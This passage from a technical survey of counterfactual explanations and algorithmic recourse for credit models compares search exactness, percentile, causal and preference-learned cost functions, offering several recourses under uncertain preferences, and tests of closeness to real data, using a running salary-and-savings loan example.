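The ranges are across datasets, and the distances include only successful searches. An earlier comparison in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* reported larger overshoot for feature tweaking, with distances 1.4 to 31.7 times the minimum L1 distance on six datasets. The method found no valid counterfactuals on two others. Overshoot measured in one setting is a poor guide to overshoot in another. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the ratio was 4.5 in the earlier comparison but 1.0 in the later one, which used a different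 implementation and more features.

Exact search is no longer very slow for forests of this size. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) reports median times of 1.4 to 11.6 seconds per counterfactual on ten datasets, including setup time.

Minimality is harder to test for neural networks. Many use ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero. In *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020) search such networks exactly with mixed-integer programming, which represents each unit's two cases with a yes-or-no variable and everything else with linear equations. But the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of units, and the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

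Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) show in *DASH* that a good heuristic can come close to the minimum. They gave exact solvers up to 60 seconds per case on networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers, and the solvers proved the minimum in 3,448 cases, about 64 per cent. The DASH heuristic came within 1 per cent of the minimum in 82.7 per cent of those cases. However, the cases that the solvers finished were probably the easier ones, and this check does not cover the networks with 16 and 32 layers.

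### What a distance shows when the search is not exact

If a heuristic search returns a valid counterfactual at distance D, the decision boundary is at most D away and could be much closer. D therefore depends on both the model and the quality of the search, and we can't tell from D alone how much is due to each.

Whether a counterfactual is minimal matters most when researchers compare people. Suppose a search returns distances of 1.25 for one refused applicant and 2.0 for another, and that these can be up to three times the true minimum. The true distances are then between 0.42 and 1.25 for the first applicant and between 0.67 and 2.0 for the second, so either could be closer to approval. Averaging over many applicants helps only if the overestimate is similar for everyone, and Khouna and colleagues warn that heuristic errors can affect individuals unevenly. If an auditor finds that women's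 counterfactuals are further away than men's, the model may be biased, or the search may work less well in the part of the input space where more of the women are.

A lower bound on the distance helps to separate the two, and some exact methods provide one even if they run out of time. If a solver had found only A, at 1.25, but had ruled out any counterfactual within 0.9375, A would be at most a third further away than the nearest one. For the auditor, a difference between two groups is firm evidence about the model if the average lower bound for one group is greater than the average distance found for the other.

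## Cost of achievement from population data and causal models

An exact search can prove that no counterfactual is nearer than the one it returns, but that counterfactual may still be hard for the applicant to achieve. A lender rarely knows how much effort a change would take a particular person, so researchers estimate the cost of achievement from information that is easier to get. Some use population data and assume that values few people reach are hard to reach. Others use a causal model, which describes how a change in one feature affects the rest.

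### Costs based on percentiles

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, measure how far a person would have to move in relation to other people. Let Qₖ(v) be the share of the population whose value for feature k is v or lower, so that Q is 0.60 for a salary at the 60th percentile. They propose two cost functions, both of which count only features that the person can change:

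maximum percentile shift = maxₖ |Qₖ(x'ₖ) − Qₖ(xₖ)|

total log-percentile shift = Σₖ log( (1 − Qₖ(xₖ)) / (1 − Qₖ(x'ₖ)) )

(The paper prints the fraction in the log formula the other way up, which would give increases a negative cost.)

The term 1 − Q is the share of people above a given value, and the log cost depends on the proportion by which that share shrinks. Moving from the 90th percentile to the 95th halves the share, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, so the cost is log 2 = 0.69. Moving from the 50th to the 55th cuts it only from 50 per cent to 45 per cent, so the cost is 0.11. The maximum percentile shift is 0.05 in both cases. Ustun and colleagues chose the log form because they expect further gains to be harder for people who already rank high. For a feature that has to fall, such as debt, applying the same idea means using the share of people below the value instead.

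Suppose that in a large set of the lender's records, a salary of 75,000 is at the 60th percentile and 100,000 is at the 80th, while savings of 25,000 are at the 50th and 30,000 at the 68th. The table also includes a counterfactual that makes half of each change, with percentiles assumed to rise evenly between these values.

| Counterfactual | Salary percentile | Savings percentile | MAD-scaled L1 | Maximum shift | Total log shift |
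|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 → 80 | 50 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| B | 60 | 50 → 68 | 1.67 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Half of each | 60 → 70 | 50 → 59 | 1.46 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

B now has a lower cost than A on both percentile measures, although A was nearer by MAD-scaled distance. The mixed counterfactual has the lowest maximum shift because that measure depends only on the largest change. The log measure sums all the changes, so B still has a slightly lower cost on it.

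Ustun and colleagues recommend the log measure for choosing which changes to suggest to a person, and the maximum shift for auditing a model, where it is easy to interpret. If the lowest possible cost for someone is 0.25, they must move some feature by at least 25 percentiles to reverse the decision.

### Auditing a model with percentile costs

For linear classifiers, a solver can search all the permitted changes and either return the lowest-cost one that reverses the decision or prove that none exists. Ustun and colleagues ran such a solver on everyone a model had refused, to find out how many had any recourse and at what cost.

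In one experiment, researchers trained several logistic regression models on data about 30,000 credit card customers, with a penalty that pushes each model to use fewer features. A stronger penalty made little difference to accuracy, but it raised the median cost of recourse from 0.20 to 0.39 and left some people with no recourse. They traced the lack of recourse to a feature that recorded whether a customer had ever defaulted, which nobody can undo. They suggest that a lender could record recent defaults instead.

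In another experiment, Ustun and colleagues used data on 150,000 borrowers to train one model on all ages and another without anyone under 35. They set both to approve 10 per cent of people. The median cost for young adults was 0.14 with the full training data and 0.66 without the under-35s. Since the population and the cost function were the same for both models, the difference comes from the models. Percentile costs work well for this comparison because a shift of 0.66 doesn't have to correspond to any particular amount of work or money.

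### Charging for actions and not for their effects

Percentile costs still treat each feature separately. Karimi and colleagues, who devised the loan example, argue that cost belongs to what a person does, and that any changes that follow from it are free. In Karimi and colleagues' example, people save 30 per cent of their salary:

savings = 0.3 × salary + U

U stands for everything else that affects a person's savings. Predicting the effect of a raise of 10,000 takes three steps:

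1. Work out U from the applicant's current values: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set the salary to 85,000.
3. Recalculate savings with the same U: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The new score is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, which is enough for approval. The raise adds 10,000 points directly and 15,000 through savings.

To compare this with A and B, take the cost of an action to be the MAD-scaled L1 distance, counted only over the features that the person acts on:

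| Action | Salary afterwards | Savings afterwards | Distance between inputs | Cost of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn 10,000 more | 85,000 | 28,000 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Earn 25,000 more (A) | 100,000 | 32,500 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| Save 5,000 more (B) | 75,000 | 30,000 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The smaller raise leads to a point further from the original input than counterfactual A is, but it has by far the lowest cost. Karimi and colleagues scaled by range instead of the MAD and found that the cost of B was about twice that of the smaller raise.

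The table also shows that an applicant who tries to achieve A by earning 25,000 more will have savings of 32,500, not the 25,000 in A, if they keep their saving habits. To arrive at A exactly, they would have to spend the extra 7,500. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on the features listed in a counterfactual generally leads to that counterfactual only if those features don't affect any others. Keeping a feature constant can also take effort, even though it adds nothing to the distance.

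Overshooting is harmless in this case, but side effects can also make recourse fail. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that considers both income and length of employment. If an applicant moves to a better-paid job, their length of employment resets to zero, and the lender may still refuse the loan. If the applicant waits for a raise in their current job, both features improve and a smaller raise may be enough.

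Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on German credit data, using causal equations they estimated by linear regression. For a 32-year-old man whom the model classed as risky, the nearest counterfactual amounted to waiting six years. The causal method suggested waiting one year and borrowing 800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 months to 22. By their cost function, this took 42 per cent less effort than the nearest counterfactual.

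Across 50 people, actions taken from nearest counterfactuals cost on average 39 per cent more than the causal actions for a logistic regression model, and 65 per cent more for a decision tree. The causal actions were certain to cost less, because the causal method minimises the same cost function used in the comparison. The percentages give the size of the difference if the estimated equations are right.

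### Assumptions that connect features to effort

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, condense the critique by Barocas and colleagues into four hidden assumptions:

- The model is stable over time.
- Explanations can ignore decisions in other areas of people's lives.
- Counterfactuals map to actions in the real world.
- The training data can put different features on a common scale.

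Percentile costs put features on a common scale by assuming that rarer values are harder to reach. By default, a change of one percentile costs the same in every feature, although Ustun and colleagues suggest that an expert could adjust this. But a value can be rare without being hard to reach. For example, few applicants may have a guarantor because few think of asking for one.

For yes-or-no features, the maximum percentile shift gives rarer attributes a lower cost, which is the reverse of what is intended. The cost of getting a guarantor equals the share of applicants who have one, so it is 0.05 if 5 per cent have a guarantor and 0.60 if 60 per cent do. The log cost is infinite in both cases because nobody ranks above "yes", so software that uses it needs a special rule for such features.

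Another approach gives each feature its own difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) does this in a simulation of people who apply repeatedly. Larger changes to difficult features are more likely to fail, and applicants who have failed several times are more likely to give up. This seems more realistic than using percentiles, but the difficulties are settings in the simulation, and the features have no causal effect on one another.

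All these methods also use one cost function for everyone, even though effort depends on a person's circumstances. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could correct this only by collecting information about people's health, families and plans. They call this a paradox, because the lender would have to invade people's privacy to respect their autonomy. The lender could instead ask people about their preferences, but they may not be able to name every constraint that matters.

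It is often unclear what action a change in a feature represents. "Earn more" could mean a new job, a raise or longer hours. Karimi and colleagues give credit scores as an example of a feature that can change but that nobody can set directly. Treating every feature as something a person can choose leads to strange advice. In the experiment on age, the solver's suggestions for a 28-year-old included increasing their number of payments 60 to 89 days late from 0 to 1, which no borrower would consider recourse even if the change spans few percentiles.

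The cost of an action may also depend on things that have nothing to do with the loan. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a person wants to change jobs to get better health insurance. Staying longer in the current job looks like a low-cost action to the lender, but this person would have to go without the better insurance. By contrast, a raise has benefits well beyond access to credit, so its net cost could be negative.

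Finally, the model may change while a person is acting on a counterfactual. If the lender raised its threshold to 230,000 while the applicant was saving, B would fall 5,000 points short. In *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) therefore search for recourse that stays valid under the worst small change to the model's parameters, and they prove an upper bound on the extra cost. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, counterfactuals near real data also cost more but tend to stay valid more often when the model changes.

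Recourse can expire even if the model stays the same. Ceccon and colleagues give an example in which a lender or employer accepts the best two of four candidates, and the cut-off score is 0.51. Both rejected candidates raise their scores to about 0.51 and reapply alongside two new candidates. One of the new candidates scores higher, so only one reapplicant gets in.

### Recourse when the causal graph is uncertain

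Calculating causal costs requires a causal graph, which shows which features affect which, and equations for the size of the effects. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that the true causal model is rarely known. They add that ignoring causality still requires a causal assumption, either that features don't affect one another or that people can hold them constant at no cost.

Data on past applicants usually aren't enough to determine whether a raise would increase an applicant's savings. Salary and savings may be correlated because higher salaries lead to higher savings, or because savings lead to higher salaries, for instance because people with savings can afford to wait for a better job. If only savings affect salary, a raise of 10,000 would leave the applicant's savings at 25,000. The score would then be 210,000, and the lender would refuse the loan again.

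The lowest-cost action that works under both graphs is counterfactual A, a raise of 25,000, which has a cost of 1.25 instead of 0.50. When the direction of the effect is uncertain, the applicant can't count on savings increasing without further action, so the cost again equals the distance to the nearest counterfactual.

Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, study this problem with more features. They take all the causal graphs equally compatible with the correlations in the data, estimate equations for each, and search for the lowest-cost action that leads to approval under every graph. An action counts as successful under a graph only if the model's expected score exceeds the threshold by a margin of two standard deviations. Because some people have no action that meets this requirement, they also tested a weaker version, in which the action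 must succeed under at least 80 per cent of the graphs.

They used simulated data, so that they could check whether each action would really have worked. Each row of the table covers 1,000 simulated people whom the model had refused:

| Features | Graphs under which the action must succeed | People offered an action | Offered actions that really work | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 of 6 | 906 | 98.9% | 1.33 |
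| 3 | 5 of 6 | 925 | 95.4% | 1.32 |
| 10 | 10 of 10 | 548 | 93.0% | 2.01 |
| 10 | 8 of 10 | 688 | 51.6% | 1.75 |
| 20 | 20 of 20 | 341 | 76.8% | 2.23 |
| 20 | 16 of 20 | 436 | 43.4% | 2.14 |

The percentages and costs are averages over ten runs, and costs are Euclidean distances over the features the person acts on. With 20 features, 95 more people received recommendations under the weaker requirement and the average cost fell slightly, but the number whose recommendation worked fell from 251 to 184. The weaker requirement allows an action to fail under four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph may be one of them. All 436 actions passed a second check against the estimated models, so people whose recommendations failed would have had no warning.

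Average costs can mislead because they include only people who were offered an action. In a simulated loan study with eight candidate causal graphs, applicants could increase their education, income or loan amount but could not directly increase their savings. Only 19 of 1,000 applicants had an action that succeeded under all eight graphs, at an average cost of 0.29. When an action had to succeed under only half the graphs, 202 applicants received a recommendation, at an average cost of 3.03. The two averages cover different groups, and the first is probably lower because the 19 applicants were already very close to approval.

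Recommended actions can fail even when the causal graph is known. Li and colleagues ran a test using only the true graph. When they estimated the effects with linear equations, although the true effects were curved, only 64.8 per cent of the recommended actions worked. With a more flexible method that also accounts for uncertainty in the equations, 99.4 per cent worked, but the share of people who received a recommendation fell from 99.5 to 89.3 per cent.

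The results would probably be worse in real lending, because the researchers assume that no hidden factor affects several features at once, and the true causal graph was always among the candidates.

### Why a low cost does not imply faithfulness

The cost of getting from x to x' depends on the two inputs, on the population and, for causal costs, on how the features affect one another. The model is used only to check that x' is valid. Suppose another lender ignores salary and approves anyone with at least 30,000 in savings. B is valid for both lenders and has the same cost, although the two models work very differently. If the lender's applicants became richer, the percentile cost of B would change even if the model stayed the same.

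The easiest action can even be a false description of the model. "Earn 10,000 more" is the best advice for the applicant if higher pay leads to higher savings, but the model doesn't approve an applicant with a salary of 85,000 and savings of 25,000. Someone who took the advice as an explanation would conclude that salary counts for two and a half times as much as it does, because the advice relies on savings rising too. Counterfactual A describes the model correctly. Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual explanation describes only what the decision-maker believes, so it can be correct without any knowledge of causes in the world.

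Ustun and colleagues say that the actions they compute do not reflect the main reasons for a prediction and are not designed to reveal how the model works. Recourse also leaves out features that people can't change, such as race in the law school example. Barocas and colleagues warn that applicants may then wrongly believe that the decision depended on things under their control.

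## Cost of achievement learned from people's choices

Percentile costs and causal models estimate effort without input from the people who would have to make it. Few people can say how many times harder it would be to earn more than to save more, but it is much easier to say which would be harder. *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2024) therefore proposes inferring numerical costs from such choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons.

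### From choices to costs

The model gives each feature f a strength β_f, which is higher if the feature is easier to change. The probability that a person judges f easier to change than g is

P(f easier than g) = exp(β_f) / (exp(β_f) + exp(β_g))

This depends only on the difference between the two strengths, which we can recover from the probability:

β_f − β_g = ln( P / (1 − P) )

Suppose the loan applicant answers four questions about whether salary or savings would be easier to raise, and picks salary three times. The estimate of P is 0.75, so the difference in strength is ln 3, or about 1.10. An even split would imply a difference of zero.

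Rawal and Lakkaraju define the cost of changing a feature as its strength with the sign reversed:

cost(f) = −β_f

Raising salary therefore costs 1.10 less than raising savings. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) applies the same model to judgments of which of two actions is more costly, so an action's strength is its cost.

Rawal and Lakkaraju prove that knowing the order of the costs isn't enough to compare two recourses. They pair each feature changed in the first recourse with each feature changed in the second, and average the probabilities that the first feature is easier to change. In their example, an applicant can get a loan by borrowing less and waiting three years, or by moving to a suburb and earning more. If the values of exp(β) are 10 for the loan amount, 3 for address, 2 for income and 1 for age, the probability that the first recourse is easier is 0.55.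 If the values are 10, 9, 8 and 1, the features are still in the same order, but the probability falls to 0.32 and the second recourse becomes the better one.

### The missing zero point

Most cost functions add up the costs of all the changes in a recourse. This causes a problem, because comparisons between features determine only the differences between costs. Suppose three features have costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5:

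| | Change features 1 and 2 | Change feature 3 | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 0.3 | 0.5 | Features 1 and 2 |
| 1 added to every cost | 2.3 | 1.5 | Feature 3 |

Both sets of costs give the same probability for every pair of features, so they fit people's answers equally well. More answers of the same kind wouldn't help, because the questions never include the option of changing nothing, which should have a cost of zero. The problem disappears only when the recourses change the same number of features.

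The costs can be negative. Rawal and Lakkaraju tested their method on simulated strengths between 0 and 1, which correspond to costs between −1 and 0. A generator that added up these costs would treat every extra change as lowering the total.

Their own rule for comparing recourses avoids this problem because it averages probabilities, which depend only on the differences between costs. But averaging can make a recourse seem easier when it requires an additional change. With the costs above, the rule gives changing feature 3 a 43 per cent chance of being easier than changing feature 2, but gives changing both features 1 and 3 a 48 per cent chance.

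The fitting method can set a zero point by using a prior, which is an assumption about which strengths are plausible before anyone has answered. Rawal and Lakkaraju use a uniform prior because more than one set of strengths may fit the answers best. A uniform prior can limit how far all the strengths shift together, but every value within its range is equally plausible.

Choudhury and colleagues, who fitted costs to real people's choices, use a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Adding the same constant to every strength doesn't change how well the strengths fit the answers, so the prior selects the version in which they average zero. It also keeps the estimates finite when someone always gives the same answer, and pulls them closer to zero when there are few answers. With a prior variance of 1, picking salary in three of four answers gives a difference in strength of about 0.68, compared with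 1.10 without the prior.

Choudhury and colleagues then reverse the signs and normalise the costs so that they add up to 1. They don't specify how, and dividing by the total is impossible because costs that average zero also add up to zero. If the costs of salary and savings are −0.55 and 0.55, for example, adding 1 to each and dividing by the new total gives 0.23 and 0.77. Taking exponentials first gives 0.25 and 0.75. Setting the lower cost to zero gives 0 and 1, so any raise in salary would have no cost. All three methods fit the applicant's answers, but they imply different trade-offs between earning and saving.

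### Choices between whole recourses

Some comparisons between single features make little sense, such as whether race or national origin is easier to change. Rawal and Lakkaraju therefore suggest asking people which of two complete recourses is easier. Their method splits each answer into comparisons between features. If someone says that borrowing less and waiting to get older is easier than moving and earning more, the method records that loan amount and age are each easier to change than both address and income. Each of these four comparisons gets a weight of one quarter.

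In simulations with 20 features, they found that this was enough to learn the cost of each feature, but they leave a proof to future work. They generated the simulated answers with their own averaging rule, so the result doesn't show that people choose this way.

Splitting the answers also loses information. A person may have chosen the first recourse only because borrowing less is easy, but age gets equal credit. If two features always appear together, they get identical records and the method can't tell them apart. Splitting also discards the number of changes, which could help fix the zero point, because someone who accepts two easy changes to avoid a hard one gives information about how the costs add up.

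*Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) objects that an earlier Bradley-Terry method by Rawal and Lakkaraju simply adds up a separate cost for each feature. An additive cost can't represent changes that are harder in combination, such as working longer hours while studying for a degree. In *HARE*, Kancheti, Vigneswaran and colleagues (2025) ask for preferences over whole counterfactuals instead of features.

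### Testing fitted costs on people

Choudhury and colleagues say that theirs is the first test of the method with real people. They put the fitted costs into a distance formula as weights:

weighted proximity = Σₖ wₖ · |xₖ − x'ₖ| / rangeₖ

This addresses another limitation of the original method, which gives a feature the same cost however much it changes.

In their pilot study, 20 online workers each saw 20 refused loan applications and chose between two recourses for each. The researchers had set the same fixed weights for everyone and used only pairs in which weighted and unweighted proximity favoured different recourses. Unweighted proximity matched 63.81 per cent of choices and sparsity matched 69.51 per cent. Proximity with the fixed weights matched only 36.29 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

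Based on the participants' explanations, the reason may be that they disagreed about which features were hard to change. One participant ranked credit score as the second easiest of the five features to change, while another ranked it as the hardest.

In the main study, the researchers therefore fitted separate weights for each person. Each of the 41 participants took part in two video interviews of about an hour. In the first, they made 25 choices between recourses, which the researchers used to fit the weights. In the second, they considered 15 new cases, each time choosing between a recourse with better unweighted proximity and one with better proximity under their own weights. On average, they chose the recourse with better weighted proximity 80.2 per cent of the time. Only two participants chose the other recourse in most cases.

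This is good evidence that personal weights are better than no weights. It doesn't show that a Bradley-Terry model is needed to obtain them, because the comparison didn't include simpler personal weights, such as weights based on each person's ranking of the features.

The second interview also tested whether people have limits on how much they will change a feature. After a participant chose a recourse, the interviewer made it more demanding in steps, such as by increasing the required income, until the participant switched to the alternative or rejected both. One participant could not realistically raise their income by more than 20 per cent without changing jobs. In a further test, people showed almost no preference for rounded numbers, choosing them in 50.64 per cent of cases.

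From these results, Choudhury and colleagues built a model of how people choose:

1. Reject any recourse that exceeds the person's limit for at least one feature.
2. From the rest, choose the recourse with the lowest weighted proximity, using the person's own weights.

The researchers report that the model predicted choices with 84.37 per cent accuracy, or 27 of 32 cases. This figure measures only the second step. The interviews about limits covered 369 cases, but in the other 337 at most one recourse was acceptable, so that step had nothing to decide. If the 32 cases were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 68 to 93 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the model using the same study, so it may be overfitted.

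The percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable:

| Result | Participants | Pairs of recourses | Choice counted as a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63.81% | 20 in the pilot | Proximity and the fixed weights disagree | Better unweighted proximity |
| 69.51% | 20 in the pilot | Same survey | Fewer features changed |
| 80.2% | 41 in the main study | Proximity and the personal weights disagree | Better personal weighted proximity |
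| 84.37% | From the main study | 32 cases with two acceptable recourses | Better personal weighted proximity |

The selection of pairs strongly affects measured accuracy. In the 15 cases with personal weights, unweighted proximity matched only about 20 per cent of choices, because the researchers had selected pairs on which it disagreed with those weights. The low figure is therefore not evidence that proximity became a worse measure after the pilot. Choudhury and colleagues claim a 34 per cent improvement over measures such as proximity, apparently by dividing 84.37 by 63, but a fair comparison would require the accuracy of both measures on the same choices.

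The setting was also simpler than real lending. The researchers generated 100,000 loan applications with five features, sampling each feature independently, so income was unrelated to education. They scored the applications with their own formula, approved the top half, and trained a decision tree that reproduced these decisions with 99.15 per cent accuracy. This gave them close control over the recourses, but participants only imagined that a lender had refused them. A person who chooses a recourse in an interview also may not carry it out, or even be willing to.

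### Language models as substitute labellers

Fitting costs from comparisons can require many answers. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and asking people about each pair several times would be tedious.

In *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) use large language models in place of human labellers, with prompts that include criteria for judging cost. They also propose four metrics to test whether popular cost functions meet the minimum requirements for meaningful distance calculations. In their experiments, methods based on the Bradley-Terry model performed best, but only when scaled up with the language-model extensions, and they recommend this combination in practice.

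Language models can produce comparisons easily, but these comparisons are not evidence of what a particular applicant would choose. A model's answer may reflect that a degree usually takes longer than paying off a small debt, but it can't take into account that the applicant is about to get a promotion unless the prompt says so. Choudhury and colleagues' participants ranked the same features very differently, so costs based on one general set of labels would miss much of what the personal weights captured.

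### Offering several options when preferences are unknown

A lender can also avoid estimating each person's costs. Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users with Uncertain Cost Functions*, propose offering a set of recourses that is likely to include at least one the person finds easy. They generate many possible cost functions and calculate the cost of the cheapest recourse in the set under each one. The average is the expected minimum cost. For a set S and n sampled cost functions C₁ to Cₙ:

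EMC(S) = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over x' in S of Cᵢ(x, x')

Suppose the lender thinks the applicant is equally likely to find earning easy or saving easy. Counterfactual A raises salary and B raises savings, as before, and the costs below are illustrative:

| Recourses offered | Cost if earning is easy | Cost if saving is easy | Expected minimum cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
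| Half of each change | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

No single recourse has an expected cost below 0.5, but offering both A and B reduces it to 0.2. The lender doesn't need to know which kind of applicant this is, because the applicant can choose between A and B.

To generate a cost function, Yadav and colleagues randomly select which features a person is willing to change and how strongly the person prefers to change each one. They then calculate costs from percentile shifts and the number of steps between values, and reduce the costs of preferred features. Each feature's cost is defined to run from 0 for no effort to 1 for maximum difficulty, or to be infinite if the change is impossible.

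The evaluation used simulated people from the Adult and COMPAS datasets. Each method could offer a person ten recourses, and the person counted as satisfied if at least one had a cost below 1, the cost of a single change of maximum difficulty.

| Method | Satisfied, Adult | Satisfied, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Actionable Recourse, the solver of Ustun and colleagues | 49.9% | 65.8% |
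| Expected minimum cost, best version | 75.8% | 83.7% |

Part of the improvement came from a better search algorithm. When the researchers used the same simple search for every objective, minimising expected cost satisfied 49.8 per cent of people, compared with 9.7 per cent for proximity and 10.1 per cent for sparsity. With their own search algorithm, minimising expected cost satisfied 68.8 per cent.

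These results depend on how the researchers simulated preferences. In the main test, people's hidden costs came from the same distribution that the method used to choose its recourses, which gave it an advantage. Satisfaction changed little when hidden costs depended on percentiles but the method assumed they depended on steps, or the reverse. It fell by about 3 percentage points when the simulated people differed more in which features they would change. But all these tests used variations on the researchers' own simulation, which can produce odd preferences. For one simulated 24-year-old, the lowest-cost way (0.009) to get a prediction of high income was to incur a capital loss.

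Yadav and colleagues also asked three computer science students to judge recourses for 100 simulated people. The students saw each person's preference scores and chose as if they were that person. They preferred the new method in 57 per cent of cases and Actionable Recourse in 25 per cent, with no preference in the rest. This suggests the new method's recourses suit the simulated preferences, but the students weren't expressing their own.

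A lender could offer a short list, because as few as three recourses gave most of the benefit in the simulations. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* combines the two approaches by showing people a set of options and learning their costs from the one they pick.

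## Closeness to real data as faithfulness

A counterfactual for a rejected loan applicant can be near the original input and easy to achieve, yet describe a person unlike anyone the lender has approved. In their paper on tabular data, Pawelczyk and colleagues treat closeness to real data as faithfulness and test for it in two ways. The counterfactual must not be an outlier among real cases with the desired decision, and a chain of short steps must connect it to those cases.

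Both tests come from Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*. They were concerned that a model has to extrapolate in regions without training data. A counterfactual from such a region may be an artifact of training, and the person who receives it can't relate it to any known case.

### The neighbour ratio

The first test uses only real cases that the model correctly puts in the desired class. For a lender, these might be applicants whom the model approves and who did repay. If a is the case in this group nearest to the counterfactual x', and b is the case nearest to a, then

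neighbour ratio = d(x', a) / d(a, b)

A ratio of about 1 or less means that x' is as close to the real cases as they are to one another. (Laugel and colleagues call this measure "proximity", a word that most researchers use for the distance between x and x'.)

Take counterfactual B from the loan example, which raises savings to 30,000, and use the MAD-scaled L1 distance. Suppose the lender's records contain these two applicants, who both repaid:

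| | Salary | Savings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual B | 75,000 | 30,000 | |
| Nearest approved applicant (a) | 75,000 | 31,200 | 1,200 / 3,000 = 0.4 from B |
| That applicant's nearest neighbour (b) | 77,000 | 31,200 | 2,000 / 20,000 = 0.1 from a |

The ratio is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, so B is four times as far from the nearest real case as that case is from its own neighbour.

Laugel and colleagues tried the measure on the iris dataset, which contains measurements of flowers from three species. They compared counterfactuals from two generators for the same flower. Growing Spheres, which looks for the nearest counterfactual, produced one with a ratio of 0.82. HCLS, which looks for the input that the model is most confident about within a maximum distance, produced one with a ratio of 12.98. Most of HCLS's counterfactuals (86.7 per cent) had ratios of 3 or less, but some reached about 14.

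The ratio depends heavily on two real cases, a and b. If a and b had identical records, the formula would divide by zero. If a were an outlier, 4.0 away from every other case, a counterfactual 4.0 away from a would still get an acceptable ratio of 1.

The local outlier factor, a standard tool for finding unusual data points, reduces this problem by using several neighbours. It compares how tightly packed the real cases are around the counterfactual with how tightly packed they are around each of its neighbours. A score near 1 means the densities are similar, and a much higher score means the counterfactual is in a sparser area than its neighbours. Laugel and colleagues describe their ratio as the local outlier factor with one neighbour. This is true for ratios above 1, but the standard formula replaces any gap smaller than the neighbour's own with the neighbour's own gap, so the 0.82 would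 become 1.

The DFKI catalogue lists other tests for outliers, including estimates of data density at x' and the share of the counterfactual's nearest neighbours that belong to its class.

### Connectedness

A counterfactual can be close to a correctly classified case but separated from it by a decision boundary. This happens when the model assigns the desired class to a small, isolated region that contains no training cases.

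The second test checks for such pockets. A counterfactual x' is connected if a chain of points links it to a correctly classified real case, every step in the chain is shorter than a set length ε, and the model gives every point the desired decision. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call such counterfactuals "justified" in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*. The chain approximates a continuous path that never crosses the decision boundary.

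With a step limit of 0.3, B is unconnected if the chain may use only real cases, because the nearest one is 0.4 away. But the original definition allows any input that the model approves. An imaginary applicant with a salary of 75,000 and savings of 30,600 would be approved and lies 0.2 from both B and applicant a, so B is connected under that definition. Requiring real cases therefore changes the test from one for gaps in the region that the model approves to one for gaps in the data.

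The second version is uninformative for a linear model, because all the inputs the model approves form one unbroken region. Even a salary of 300,000 with savings of 25,000 would count as justified for the lender's formula.

More complicated models do have pockets. Laugel and colleagues looked for them around each test input, in a ball that reaches as far as the nearest correctly classified training case of another class. They sampled points in the ball, kept those that the model put in the other class, and grouped them into clusters joined by short steps. If a cluster had no link to a real case, even after they widened the search, they counted its members as unjustified. They then ran three generators on the inputs where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified:

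| Data and model | Inputs with any unjustified counterfactual nearby | Average share of nearby counterfactuals that are unjustified | Justified output from generators in high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons (simulated), random forest | 37% | 7.0% | 67 to 83% |
| Boston house prices, support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% | 93 to 100% |
| Boston house prices, random forest | 63% | 16.0% | 84 to 100% |
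| Reoffending, random forest | 81% | 26.6% | 94 to 98% |

The first column overstates the problem for these generators. On the reoffending data, four in five inputs had an unjustified counterfactual nearby, but the generators rarely returned one, even in the riskiest cases. The lowest share of justified output was 63 per cent, on the iris data. LORE, the generator that changes the fewest features, did at least as well as the others on every dataset. Laugel and colleagues suggest that its counterfactuals lie further from the original input and so are more likely to fall outside the pockets where counterfactuals are unjustified.

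### Faithfulness and cost on credit data

Pawelczyk and colleagues built a generator, C-CHVAE, that searches near real data from the start. It relies on an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses each record into a short list of numbers and a decoder turns such a list back into a record. The search has four steps:

1. Compress the person's record into a code.
2. Sample random codes at a small distance from it.
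3. Decode each one into a full record, keeping features such as age fixed.
4. Ask the model for its decision on each record, and look further out if none gets the desired one.

A slightly changed latent code tends to decode into a record that resembles real ones. If the search leaves the range of codes seen in training, the generator reports that no counterfactual fits the data.

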